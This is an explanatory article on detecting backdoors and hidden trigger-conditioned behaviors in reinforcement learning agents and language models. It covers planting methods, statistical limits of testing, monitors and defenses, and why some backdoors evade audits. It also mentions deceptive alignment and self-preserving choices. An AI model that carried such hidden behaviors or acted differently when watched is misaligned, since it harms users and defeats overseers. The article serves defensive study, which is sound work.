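# How to measure whether a hidden conditional behavior exists in a sequential agent

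## What a hidden conditional behavior is and what detecting one means

A hidden conditional behavior is behavior that an artificial agent shows only under a particular condition and that ordinary testing does not reveal. When someone plants it deliberately, researchers call it a backdoor or a trojan, and the trigger is the condition that activates it. A self-driving vehicle with a backdoor might complete every test drive without a fault, then steer into an obstacle when two other vehicles are in certain positions beside it.

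Hidden conditional behaviors became a concern because training a capable agent is expensive, and many users instead download a finished one or buy it from an outside developer. They rarely see the data or rewards that shaped it. An auditor without that information has to judge whether the agent contains a behavior that nobody has yet seen it perform. Most controlled experiments on this question use small agents that play games or navigate. The experimenters plant the triggers themselves, because otherwise nobody would know the right answer.

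### An agent that acts in steps

These agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of sensor readings, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward and the next observation. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and a trajectory is the ordered record of its observations, actions and rewards.

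Training adjusts the network's weights (its numerical settings) to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. This training doesn't force a policy to act the same way in every situation. If the rewards favor one way of acting in most situations and the opposite way in a few, a large enough network can learn both. An agent built on a language model follows the same loop, with text as its observations and commands or code as its actions.

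### Two policies in one network

The usual formal definition comes from Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*. In state s, the backdoored policy π acts as follows:

π(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger has appeared, and π_win(s) otherwise.

Here π_win is a competent policy and π_fail is one that loses as fast as it can. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) still uses the same two-line formula. If the formula were written as a program, anyone reading the code would see the branch. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a single network to imitate both policies. An auditor who inspects that network finds only weights, with no visible point where one policy switches to the other.

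*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) requires only an approximate match, so a backdoored policy is close to a clean policy on ordinary inputs and close to the attacker's chosen target on triggered inputs. An auditor can try to measure any gap between the backdoored and clean policies on ordinary inputs. If they matched exactly there, no behavioral test without the trigger could tell them apart. The attacker's target also need not be failure. Yu and colleagues point out that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, so a method that only watches for a drop in score would miss such a backdoor.

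The other refinement is a control, which is needed because clean agents also perform badly on strange inputs. A bad reaction to one therefore does not establish a backdoor. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions to address this. The backdoored policy must earn nearly the same return as a clean one in the ordinary environment. Its return must fall far below that level when the trigger is present. The clean policy's return must barely change when it meets the same trigger.

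*TrojDRL* describes itself as the first demonstration of a backdoor in deep reinforcement learning agents, though Wang and colleagues also credit a separate 2019 experiment with a maze-walking agent. The *TrojDRL* agents played Atari games about as well as clean agents until a small patch of pixels appeared, and defenses built for image classifiers did not work on them. *BACKDOORL* then showed that an attacker can trigger a backdoor through an opponent's movements, without tampering with the agent's observations. In simulated two-player contests, this trigger reduced the victim's win rate by between 17% and 37%.

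An attacker can plant such a behavior by tampering with the training data or rewards, or by editing the weights of a trained network. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe both methods in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a US intelligence research program on trojans. They also describe "natural" trojans, which networks acquire by accident when they learn a false shortcut from their training data.

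### The lava grid

A small navigation task illustrates the definitions. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) trained clean and backdoored agents in a grid called LavaWorld. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a green square in the bottom right. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and stepping on lava ends the episode. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and it sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. Reaching the goal at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the maximum number of steps, and everything else earns nothing. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that arrives at step 20 scores about 0.93.

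In the basic version, the experimenters create the trigger by adding a constant to the numbers that encode the observation or multiplying them by a constant. The environment never produces such an observation by itself, so the trigger is out-of-distribution. To use it, an attacker would have to alter the observation between the agent's sensor and its network, which is hard in most real systems.

Randomized LavaWorld removes that obstacle. Ten lava squares fall at random on an eleven-by-eleven grid, and the trigger is a cross of five lava squares, one in the center and one on each side. Random placement could produce this cross, though it rarely does, so the cross is an in-distribution trigger, meaning one built from observations that could occur in the agent's normal environment. An attacker could set it up by arranging the scene. When a backdoored agent has the cross in view, it walks into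 one of the cross's lava squares instead of continuing to the goal.

On ordinary episodes, scores give no hint of any of this:

| Randomized LavaWorld agents | Reached the goal, no trigger | Mean reward, no trigger | Score on the trigger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, convolutional network | 100% | 0.93 | 25% |
| Clean, fully connected network | 100% | 0.93 | 23% |
| Backdoored, either network | 100% | 0.93 | 93% |

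For the last column, Ashcraft and colleagues scored each trigger episode according to whether the agent had seen the cross. If it had not, going to the goal still counted as correct, which probably explains most of the clean agents' 23% to 25%. The 93% is therefore the share of episodes in which backdoored agents did what they were trained to do, not exactly the share in which they walked into lava.

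The scores match partly because Ashcraft and colleagues analyzed only agents that passed 90% on both tests. Across their wider set of training runs in this environment, 99 of 741 attempts to plant a backdoor reached 95% on the triggered task. Planting this kind of trigger was therefore unreliable, at least with their simple method. The low success rate offers an auditor little reassurance, because an attacker can discard the failed agents, as the experimenters did.

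The cross is an instant trigger, because a single observation contains all of it. A sequential trigger is a pattern spread over several steps, such as the run of four consecutive actions that Yu and colleagues use as an illustration. Ashcraft and colleagues built a similar trigger into a task called Colorful Memory. The agent sees an object in a starting room, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the far end. The walls are randomly colored, and one version of the trigger combines the colors of three squares in the starting room with those of nine squares near the end of the corridor. With six colors, there are about 2.2 billion such combinations. When the agent sees the combination that serves as the trigger, it picks the object that doesn't match.

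It can be unclear whether a sequential trigger counts as in-distribution. In a fourth environment, Ashcraft and colleagues had two moving blocks hold fixed positions on either side of a wheeled robot. This arrangement could occur by chance at any single moment, but it would almost never last long. Ashcraft and colleagues leave open whether such a trigger is in-distribution for agents that take in several steps at once.

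### Three questions in one word

Papers on this subject use "detection" to mean at least three things: determining whether a policy contains a hidden behavior, determining whether that behavior is currently active, and identifying what triggers it. A method can do one of these without doing the other two, as the lava grid shows.

Policy-level detection tests whether an agent contains a hidden conditional behavior. In the TrojAI program, research teams submitted software that examined a trained agent and returned only the estimated probability that the agent contained a trojan. Randomized LavaWorld supplied 814 of the agents. An auditor can reject an agent based on a correct high estimate, but the estimate gives no information about the cross of lava, and an operator cannot use it to predict when the agent is about to step into one.

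*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studies a backdoor triggered by a cross in a variant of LavaWorld. The clean and backdoored agents both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 trigger-free episodes. The researchers recorded the normal range of the network's activations, the values its internal units take as it processes an observation, and set an alarm to go off when too many units left that range. It went off in 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it. An operator could use the alarm to hand control to a human, but it does not identify the cross as the cause. If the cross never appears, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the policy is clean.

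Vyas and colleagues classify whole episodes. Step-level detection is finer-grained, checking at each step whether the hidden behavior is active. Guo and Huang's *PolicyGuard* works at this level. So does *TMT* (2026), which monitors robot policies that take images and instructions as input. It can raise an alarm each time the robot queries its policy.

The third question, what the trigger is, requires a search. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) defines detection as finding a sequence of opponent actions that makes the suspect agent do badly. Such a sequence is good evidence of a hidden conditional behavior, provided a clean agent does not fail in the same way. If the search finds none, the policy may be clean or the search may have missed the trigger.

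An auditor of a language model can also identify a hidden behavior's trigger even when its verdict on whether such a behavior exists is unreliable. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a small open-weight model to write secure code when it appeared to be working alone and vulnerable code when the prompt suggested that it was one of several cooperating agents. They then asked another AI model to audit 36 unlabeled samples of its output, and ran this audit ten times each for the backdoored model and the unmodified one. The auditing model reported a hidden policy in 10 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and 9 of 10 on the unmodified one, so this verdict barely distinguished the two. However, it named the correct trigger in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and in none on the unmodified one.

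In this test, the question that looked harder was the more informative one. But the conditions were favorable, because the samples included outputs from both kinds of context, and the model inserted vulnerabilities almost always in one and never in the other. The test also involved only one backdoored model and one clean one.

### What the auditor can see, and how to count errors

The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the agent. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, which Vyas and colleagues' alarm requires. Some methods need access between the two. For example, *BehaviorGuard* needs the probability the policy gave to every action, but an ordinary record of behavior contains only the action taken.

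Access to clean data or a simulator matters as much as access to the network's internals. *PolicyGuard* treats the agent as a black box but needs a clean environment in which to record normal behavior. *Plan2Cleanse* needs no clean data but requires a simulator to test candidate triggers. Chen and colleagues compared nine defenses, including their own, and found that six require the model's parameters and five require clean data. A customer who can reach the agent only through a company's interface may therefore be unable to use a method that performs well in a paper.

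A detector's detection rate is the share of true cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the auditor treats a case as suspicious.

Suppose a detector scores four backdoored policies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05:

| Flag scores above | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
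|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.85 |

AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored policy higher than a random clean one. Here the backdoored policy scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is the same in every row because it depends only on how the detector ranks the policies.

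TrojAI's evaluators adopted AUROC as their main measure because their earlier measure penalized detectors that separated the two groups well but reported badly calibrated probabilities. But an auditor can't tell from AUROC where to set the threshold, or whether any threshold gives a tolerable number of false alarms.

The meaning of a rate also depends on its unit. Wang and Mannby's false positive rate of 90% is a share of audits, while Vyas and colleagues' 3% is a share of episodes. At 3%, an agent that runs 1,000 harmless episodes a day would set off about 30 false alarms daily. A monitor with a 3% false positive rate per step would raise far more, because each episode contains many steps.

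### Why steps make the problem harder

A hidden conditional behavior is harder to detect in a sequential agent than in an image classifier. A classifier takes one picture and returns one label, so an auditor can add a suspected trigger to each picture in a fixed set and count the labels that change. The order of the pictures doesn't matter, and each has a correct label to check against. With an agent, the auditor has no fixed set of inputs, the order of inputs matters, and there isn't a correct action to check against at every step.

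A trigger can extend over many steps, so that no single observation reveals it. In *BACKDOORL* the trigger movement was standing still, which looks harmless at any one moment. Chen and colleagues describe triggers that last tens or hundreds of steps. The number of possible triggers multiplies with each added step. An opponent with three possible moves has 59,049 different sequences of ten moves and about 3.5 billion of twenty.

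The agent's actions also change what it observes next. In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent can reach the goal without ever seeing the cross, so 1,000 episodes with a cross on the grid may test the trigger fewer than 1,000 times. One different turn early in an episode brings different squares into view, which lead to different choices, and soon the two trajectories have no matching steps to compare. This happens as readily between two clean agents as between a clean agent and a backdoored one.

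There is usually no single correct action at each step, as Vyas and colleagues note. Turning left may be part of a good route or the start of a bad one, and the auditor often cannot tell which until later.

The harm may come long after the trigger. If a Colorful Memory agent responds only to the colors of the starting room, everything it does along the corridor looks normal, and its one wrong act is the choice of object at the end. Wang and colleagues trained their victim agents to lose quickly because the agents had to keep losing after the opponent stopped giving the signal, and this kind of network retains such a signal for at most hundreds of steps. A monitor that must judge each action before the agent takes it, as *PolicyGuard* does, has to work without the part of the trajectory that would show the damage, while a monitor that waits for the whole episode gives its verdict only after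 the agent has failed.

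## What probability and theory say about finding a rare behavior

The simplest audit, which needs no monitor, is to run the agent many times and check whether it ever misbehaves. If it never does, the auditor can calculate how common the behavior could still be.

### What failure-free runs establish

Suppose the hidden behavior appears with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, and the auditor always recognizes it. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the harder it becomes to explain an unbroken series of clean runs. By convention, the auditor rules out any p that would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

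p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the behavior's rate is about 0.3%. An agent with that rate would show the behavior about 3,000 times in a million deployed runs. Lowering the bound to one expected activation per million runs would take about three million clean runs, three times as many as the deployment itself.

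In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. A typical trained agent fell in one episode out of 110,000. A tester needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which was more than the number used to train the agent. Of 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never fell in random testing, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

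The 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a valid bound, not the probability that this particular agent is safe, which also depends on how common compromised agents are.

The calculation also assumes that test runs resemble deployed runs, and a trigger breaks that assumption. The probability p is the product t × q, where t is the chance that the trigger appears in a run and q is the chance that the behavior follows when it does. Runs without the behavior put an upper bound on p, but not on q alone. In the Colorful Memory task, one trigger was a single combination of wall colors out of about 2.2 billion. If all combinations are equally likely, an agent that always shows the behavior when the trigger appears will almost certainly pass 1,000 test episodes. If someone then sets the walls to the trigger colors, t rises to 1, and the auditor's bound of 0.3%, which was correct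 for randomly colored walls, no longer applies.

Deployment can also drift away from test conditions without an attacker, for instance when customers put an agent to a new use. The runs may not be independent either. If a simulator always starts from the same position and the agent always takes its most probable action, 1,000 runs may all be identical.

### Triggers spread over several steps

A hidden behavior is much harder to find when its trigger is a sequence. Suppose the auditor controls the agent's opponent and picks one of five actions at random at each step. The trigger is a specific sequence of ten consecutive actions, and each run lasts 200 steps.

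There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible ten-step series, and a series can start at any of 191 points in the run. The expected number of times the trigger occurs in a run is therefore 191/9,765,625, or about 0.00002. Random play hits the trigger in roughly two runs per 100,000. Dividing 3 by this probability gives about 150,000 runs for a 95% chance of one activation. Each further step multiplies the work by about five:

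| Trigger length | Chance of a hit per run | Runs for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 6% | 48 |
| 10 steps | 2 in 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 15 steps | 6 in a billion | 490 million |
| 20 steps | 2 in a trillion | 1.6 trillion |

Repetitive triggers take somewhat longer to hit than the table shows. If the trigger is ten steps of standing still, eleven such steps in a row contain it twice, so the same number of occurrences falls into fewer runs. The auditor then needs about 190,000 runs instead of 150,000.

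If the trigger is any of 1,000 different ten-step sequences instead of just one, random play needs roughly a thousandth as many runs to hit it. Ordinary test matches could be less likely than random play to include the trigger, because a competent opponent has no reason to stand still for ten steps. A million games between good players might never include it.

Someone must also notice the activation. If reviewers recognize only one activation in ten, the number of runs needed rises from 150,000 to 1.5 million. False alarms add to the work. The alarm that Vyas and colleagues built has a 3% false-alarm rate, so 150,000 runs would produce about 4,500 false alarms, compared with about three real activations.

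Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, give a formula that covers both parts of the job, hitting a trigger and recognizing it. They study image classifiers, but the calculation needs only trials with a yes-or-no outcome that the auditor can repeat. The auditor draws L candidate triggers at random, tests each one r times, and accepts a candidate if it causes the bad outcome often enough. The chance of failure is at most δ if

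L = (1/ρ) ln(2/δ) and r = (1/2η²) ln(4L/δ).

Here ρ is the share of candidates that work, and η is the smallest gap between any candidate's true success rate and the threshold for accepting it. In the ten-step example, a candidate is a full 200-step series of opponent moves, so ρ is about 0.00002. If the agent loses 40% of its matches normally and 90% after the trigger, and the auditor sets the threshold halfway, at 65%, then η is 0.25. For a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 189,000 candidates with 133 tests each, or 25 million runs. An auditor who repeated only the series that led to a loss would need far fewer runs, but would still need the original 150,000 or so to hit the trigger once.

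### Estimating failures too rare to wait for

In random testing, most runs cover situations where nothing is likely to go wrong. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, shifts the runs toward dangerous situations and then corrects for the shift.

Suppose 1% of a car's routes are icy, the car crashes on one icy drive in 1,000, and it never crashes elsewhere. The overall crash rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 random drives would probably include no crash. If half of the 10,000 drives are on icy routes instead, about five will end in a crash. Icy routes are 50 times as common in this sample as in normal driving, so each crash counts as 1/50, or 0.02, of a crash. The estimated overall crash rate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

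Testers can focus on risky starting conditions only if they know which ones are risky. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict, from an episode's starting conditions, how likely the agent was to fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so they used failures from earlier, weaker versions of it. They then ran the finished agent from the starting conditions with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, this search found a fall by a humanoid agent in 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it found a collision in 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

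Estimating the probability of failure took more work than finding a single failure, because the tester has to cover every kind of failure. Getting within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95% of the time took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. This is reasonable for failures such as falling over, but much less so for a backdoor. For example, an early driving agent's crashes on sharp bends provide no information about a trigger made of two vehicles in certain positions. A buyer would also rarely have the earlier versions.

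Suppose that, in the icy-road example, one drive in 100,000, always on a dry road, contains a trigger that makes the car crash, and the predictor misses it. The true crash rate is now two in 100,000, but the 5,000 dry test drives have only about a 5% chance of including the trigger. If none of them includes it, the estimate stays at half the true rate. If one does, that crash has a weight of almost 2 instead of 0.02, and the estimate jumps to about ten times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimator collapse.

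Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest test queries. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts looks safe after one attempt. The model's output probabilities can show the remaining risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this risk for every test query, take the ten highest values and extend their trend to a larger number of queries.

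Let p now be the risk that only one query in N exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, among the riskiest queries, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with ln N, so each tenfold increase in N divides −ln p by about the same number. Suppose p is one in a million for N = 100 and one in 10,000 for N = 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a division by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 4.1 for N = 100,000, or a risk of 1.7%. A tester whose riskiest query out of 1,000 draws out the behavior about once in 10,000 attempts would thus predict that the riskiest of 100,000 deployment queries will draw it out about once in 60 attempts.

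Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about making dangerous substances to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions from a developer. The average error for the worst instruction was 5 percentage points. In both cases, the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

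Work in 2026 has mostly made sampling more efficient. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a single query, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe model that is more likely to produce harmful ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model but shifts samples toward partial answers that seem, based on the model's internal representations, to be heading for the rare event.

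Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. To study excessively long answers, for example, they find the prompts that produce the longest answers, generate variations on those prompts and repeat the process with a higher threshold. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, 10% of the next set pass the second and 30% of the last set reach the target, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But they describe the results as reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behavior would occur in deployment, because another model's vocabulary shapes the artificial prompts.

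### Why extrapolation needs near-misses

Each of these methods needs a signal that something is getting closer to failure. Eshra and colleagues use the length of the answer, and Jones and colleagues use the small but measurable risk in queries that haven't yet failed. Uesato and colleagues had only a binary signal, whether or not the humanoid fell, so they rejected the kind of stepwise method that Eshra and colleagues later used.

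A sharply defined trigger may leave no such signal in the test episodes. Suppose an agent behaves exactly like a clean one except when it sees one color combination out of 2.2 billion. Its ten riskiest test episodes are then the same as a clean agent's. A line fitted to them forecasts the clean agent's behavior at larger scale, and more measurements of those episodes, however accurate, would not reveal the trigger. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a behavior is much rarer than one in n, its observed rate in n ordinary samples is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

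Partial feedback can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a combination lock has ten dials with five positions each. Someone who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try all 9,765,625 combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct position, 50 tries are enough.

Hwang and Seok prove limits on how quickly a searcher can find the trigger of a backdoored classifier. The searcher has unlimited computing power and knows that the model is one of H possible backdoored models, each with its own trigger. If each query reveals only whether a candidate trigger worked, the searcher needs H − 1 queries in the worst case. If the searcher also sees which wrong label the model returned, the number can fall to roughly the logarithm of H. With 48 possible models, the searcher needs 47 queries with yes-or-no feedback and only 5 when the labels are as informative as possible. In another set of 48,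 where the same labels occurred equally often but separated the models less well, the searcher needed 15. An auditor who sees only whether a game-playing agent won or lost is in nearly the same position as the searcher with yes-or-no feedback.

Real triggers are often less specific than the ideal one. Hwang and Seok cite evidence that patterns other than the planted trigger can activate the same backdoor, which can help a search find it. They also cite an attack that trains the model to ignore close variants of its trigger, so an auditor cannot rely on finding such patterns. A partial trigger might change a network's activations even when it doesn't change its actions, but an auditor needs white-box access to detect this.

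### When a defender can recognize a triggered input

An auditor who has to find the trigger may face billions of candidates. A monitor that watches the deployed agent has an easier task, because the attacker eventually has to present the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognize it at that moment. They define the problem as a game with four steps:

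1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1 for each input.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must differ from f on the trigger, but may differ on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

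The defender has a complete description of the function, so this is white-box access. In the terms used here, the task is step-level detection.

The result depends on the attacker's strategy having to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could start with a function that already gave an odd answer on that trigger and produce f* by changing that answer to a normal one. The two cases would then look the same to the defender, who could only guess.

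Under these rules, and with unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is 1 − Θ(VC × ε), or one half if that is larger, where Θ means "up to a constant factor." VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the class can produce all eight patterns of 0s and 1s on some set of three inputs, but not all sixteen on any set of four, its dimension is 3.

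The proof gives the defender a method. The attacker has changed the function on only a share ε of inputs, so a sample of fewer than about 1/ε inputs will probably contain none of the changed ones. The defender learns a new function from such a sample and compares its prediction on the suspicious input with the actual answer. Repeating this with many samples and taking a majority vote removes most of the errors. The method fails if the class of functions is so flexible that a sample small enough to avoid the changed inputs is too small to learn from.

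With the constants in the proof sketch, the defender has 95% confidence for a class of dimension 1,000 if the backdoor changes no more than about three inputs in a million. A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing, but it forces the attacker to build a more unusual function, which is easier to recognize with this kind of monitoring once the trigger is present.

An auditor cannot apply the theorem directly to a large neural network. The dimension of a network grows with its number of weights, so the permitted ε becomes tiny. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time. Finally, the theorem assumes independently sampled inputs, but an agent's observations depend on its earlier actions.

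Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with limited time. If an algorithm can learn a class of functions efficiently, a defender can also protect it efficiently. The reverse does not always hold, and decision trees suggest why. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and a branch that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of a long series of questions. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree is not too large, the defender can count the questions a suspicious input passes through and raise an alarm if there are too many. This takes no more time than running the tree once.

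Other functions can hide a backdoor from such an inspection. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula whose backdoor changes its answer on a single input. When the formula runs on random inputs, each component still receives every possible pattern of its own inputs at least one time in eight, so no component shows anything unusual on the trigger. They also prove that, if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defender can do appreciably better than guessing when the function can be any reasonably small logical circuit.

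### Removing the trigger without finding it

A defender may not need to recognize the trigger if they can remove it from the agent's observations. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues do this in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They estimate a "safe subspace" from clean runs and project every later observation onto it.

Suppose, for example, that two sensors always give equal readings in normal operation, such as (3, 3) or (5, 5), so clean observations lie along a line. An attacker who changes (3, 3) to (4, 2) moves the observation off the line. Projection replaces it with the nearest point on the line, which is (3, 3), and this removes the trigger. If the attacker instead changes (3, 3) to (4, 4), the observation stays on the line and projection leaves the trigger intact.

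With many sensors, the defender finds the d directions in which clean observations vary most, keeps those and discards the rest. Bharti and colleagues prove that the agent then performs within ε of the best possible return even when the attacker uses the trigger. Here ε is a loss of return, not the share of changed inputs in Christiano and colleagues' game. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, restate the conditions:

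- The trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions.
- The backdoored policy acts like the best policy on clean observations.
- The policy is smooth, meaning that its output changes by at most L times as much as its input.
- The triggered observations have a bounded average size.
- The defender can collect observations from an environment known to be free of triggers.

They give the bound on the lost return as

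L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + estimation error,

where D is the number of values in an observation, γ is the discount factor and each λ is the variance of clean observations in one of the discarded directions. The first term is the price of throwing away some normal information. It grows with L, so the guarantee is weaker for a policy that reacts violently to a faint trigger.

The number of clean interactions needed in the worst case is on the order of D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). Suppose an observation has 160 values (D), the discount factor (γ) is 0.99, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the greatest possible return is 100. Getting within 10 (ε) of the best return would then take about 160 million interactions, ignoring constant factors. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In simulations of an agent that manages a mobile network, Uddin and colleagues found that a calibration sample of eight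 restored all the lost return.

But those results relied on triggers that the experimenters had confined to the discarded directions. They then let the triggers alter the same signal measurements that the policy used. They did this for the *TrojDRL* attack and three other published ones:

| Attack | Share of the trigger's length outside the safe subspace | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
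| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| *TrojDRL* | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Recovery falls quickly partly because the parts of a trigger inside and outside the subspace are perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. A trigger with 67% of its length outside the subspace still has 74% of its length inside. For the last three attacks, the amount the projection removed also detected the trigger poorly, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62.

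Vyas and colleagues had already shown, using the Atari game Breakout, that an attacker can violate the first condition in a natural-looking way. In Breakout, the player knocks tiles out of a wall with a ball. When the trigger was a small white square in the corner of the screen, Bharti and colleagues' method removed it and the agent recovered. The agent did not recover when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall. Missing tiles are a normal part of the game, so the safe subspace had to include them. Keeping more or fewer directions made little difference.

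The weakness comes partly from using straight lines and flat surfaces to describe normal observations. Uddin and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce clean observations and can capture curved patterns. Passing each observation through it recovered at least 94% of the lost return for all four attacks. That result has no comparable guarantee, and a trigger that looks exactly like a normal observation would presumably get through an autoencoder too.

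### "Some backdoors cannot be found" and "this backdoor cannot be found"

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a sufficiently skilled attacker could build a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect (summarized by Christiano and colleagues). The result does not show that any particular suspect agent contains such a backdoor, or that a backdoor planted by simpler means is hard to find.

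An auditor would need some reason to think that the attacker used such a construction before concluding that this backdoor cannot be found. The backdoors in the lava grid and the Atari games came from ordinary training with altered observations and rewards, which is not designed to hide a backdoor cryptographically. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their impossibility proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

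They are particularly interested in deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when they are absent. Because nobody plants this behavior, its trigger isn't picked at random, and their positive results do not carry over directly. But the developer has the whole training record, which the defender in their game lacks. In their construction, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

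A method that finds planted triggers may still miss other backdoors, but an auditor can support a narrower claim. For example, if the agent had a ten-step trigger over five actions, 150,000 random runs would have activated it with 95% probability and the monitor would have detected it, but the monitor reported nothing. Someone who disagrees can then dispute the length of the trigger, the randomness of the runs or the quality of the monitor.

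## Evidence from actions: finding anomalies in trajectories

An auditor who runs an agent 150,000 times can't watch every run, so software must pick out the few in which a hidden behavior appears. The auditor doesn't know what triggers the behavior or what the agent will do when triggered, but can usually record how the agent acts when nothing is wrong.

In anomaly detection, the auditor records trajectories in an environment believed to be free of triggers, fits a statistical model to them, and scores new behavior by how far it departs from the model. A high enough score raises an alarm. Banks use the same approach to spot stolen cards without knowing in advance what a thief will buy.

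An alarm shows only that the agent is acting unusually, which a clean agent may also do in a situation the recorded runs didn't cover.

### Drift in action probabilities

*BehaviorGuard*, by Yu and colleagues, starts from the probability that the policy gives to each possible action. From trigger-free runs, the auditor calculates the mean μₖ and the standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. The standard deviation measures how much that probability usually varies. At each later step t, the drift score is

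BDS_t = ½ Σₖ ((p_{t,k} − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

where p_{t,k} is the probability that the policy now gives to action k. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a change count for more when that action's probability is normally steady.

Suppose an agent has three actions, and compare an ordinary step with a suspicious one:

| Action | Clean mean | Standard deviation | Ordinary step | Squared difference | Suspicious step | Squared difference |
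|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 36.0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 196.0 |
| **Drift score (half the sum)** | | | | **0.28** | | **117** |

Most of the 117 comes from action C, which the clean agent almost never favors. The average score for clean steps is half the number of actions, which is 1.5 here.

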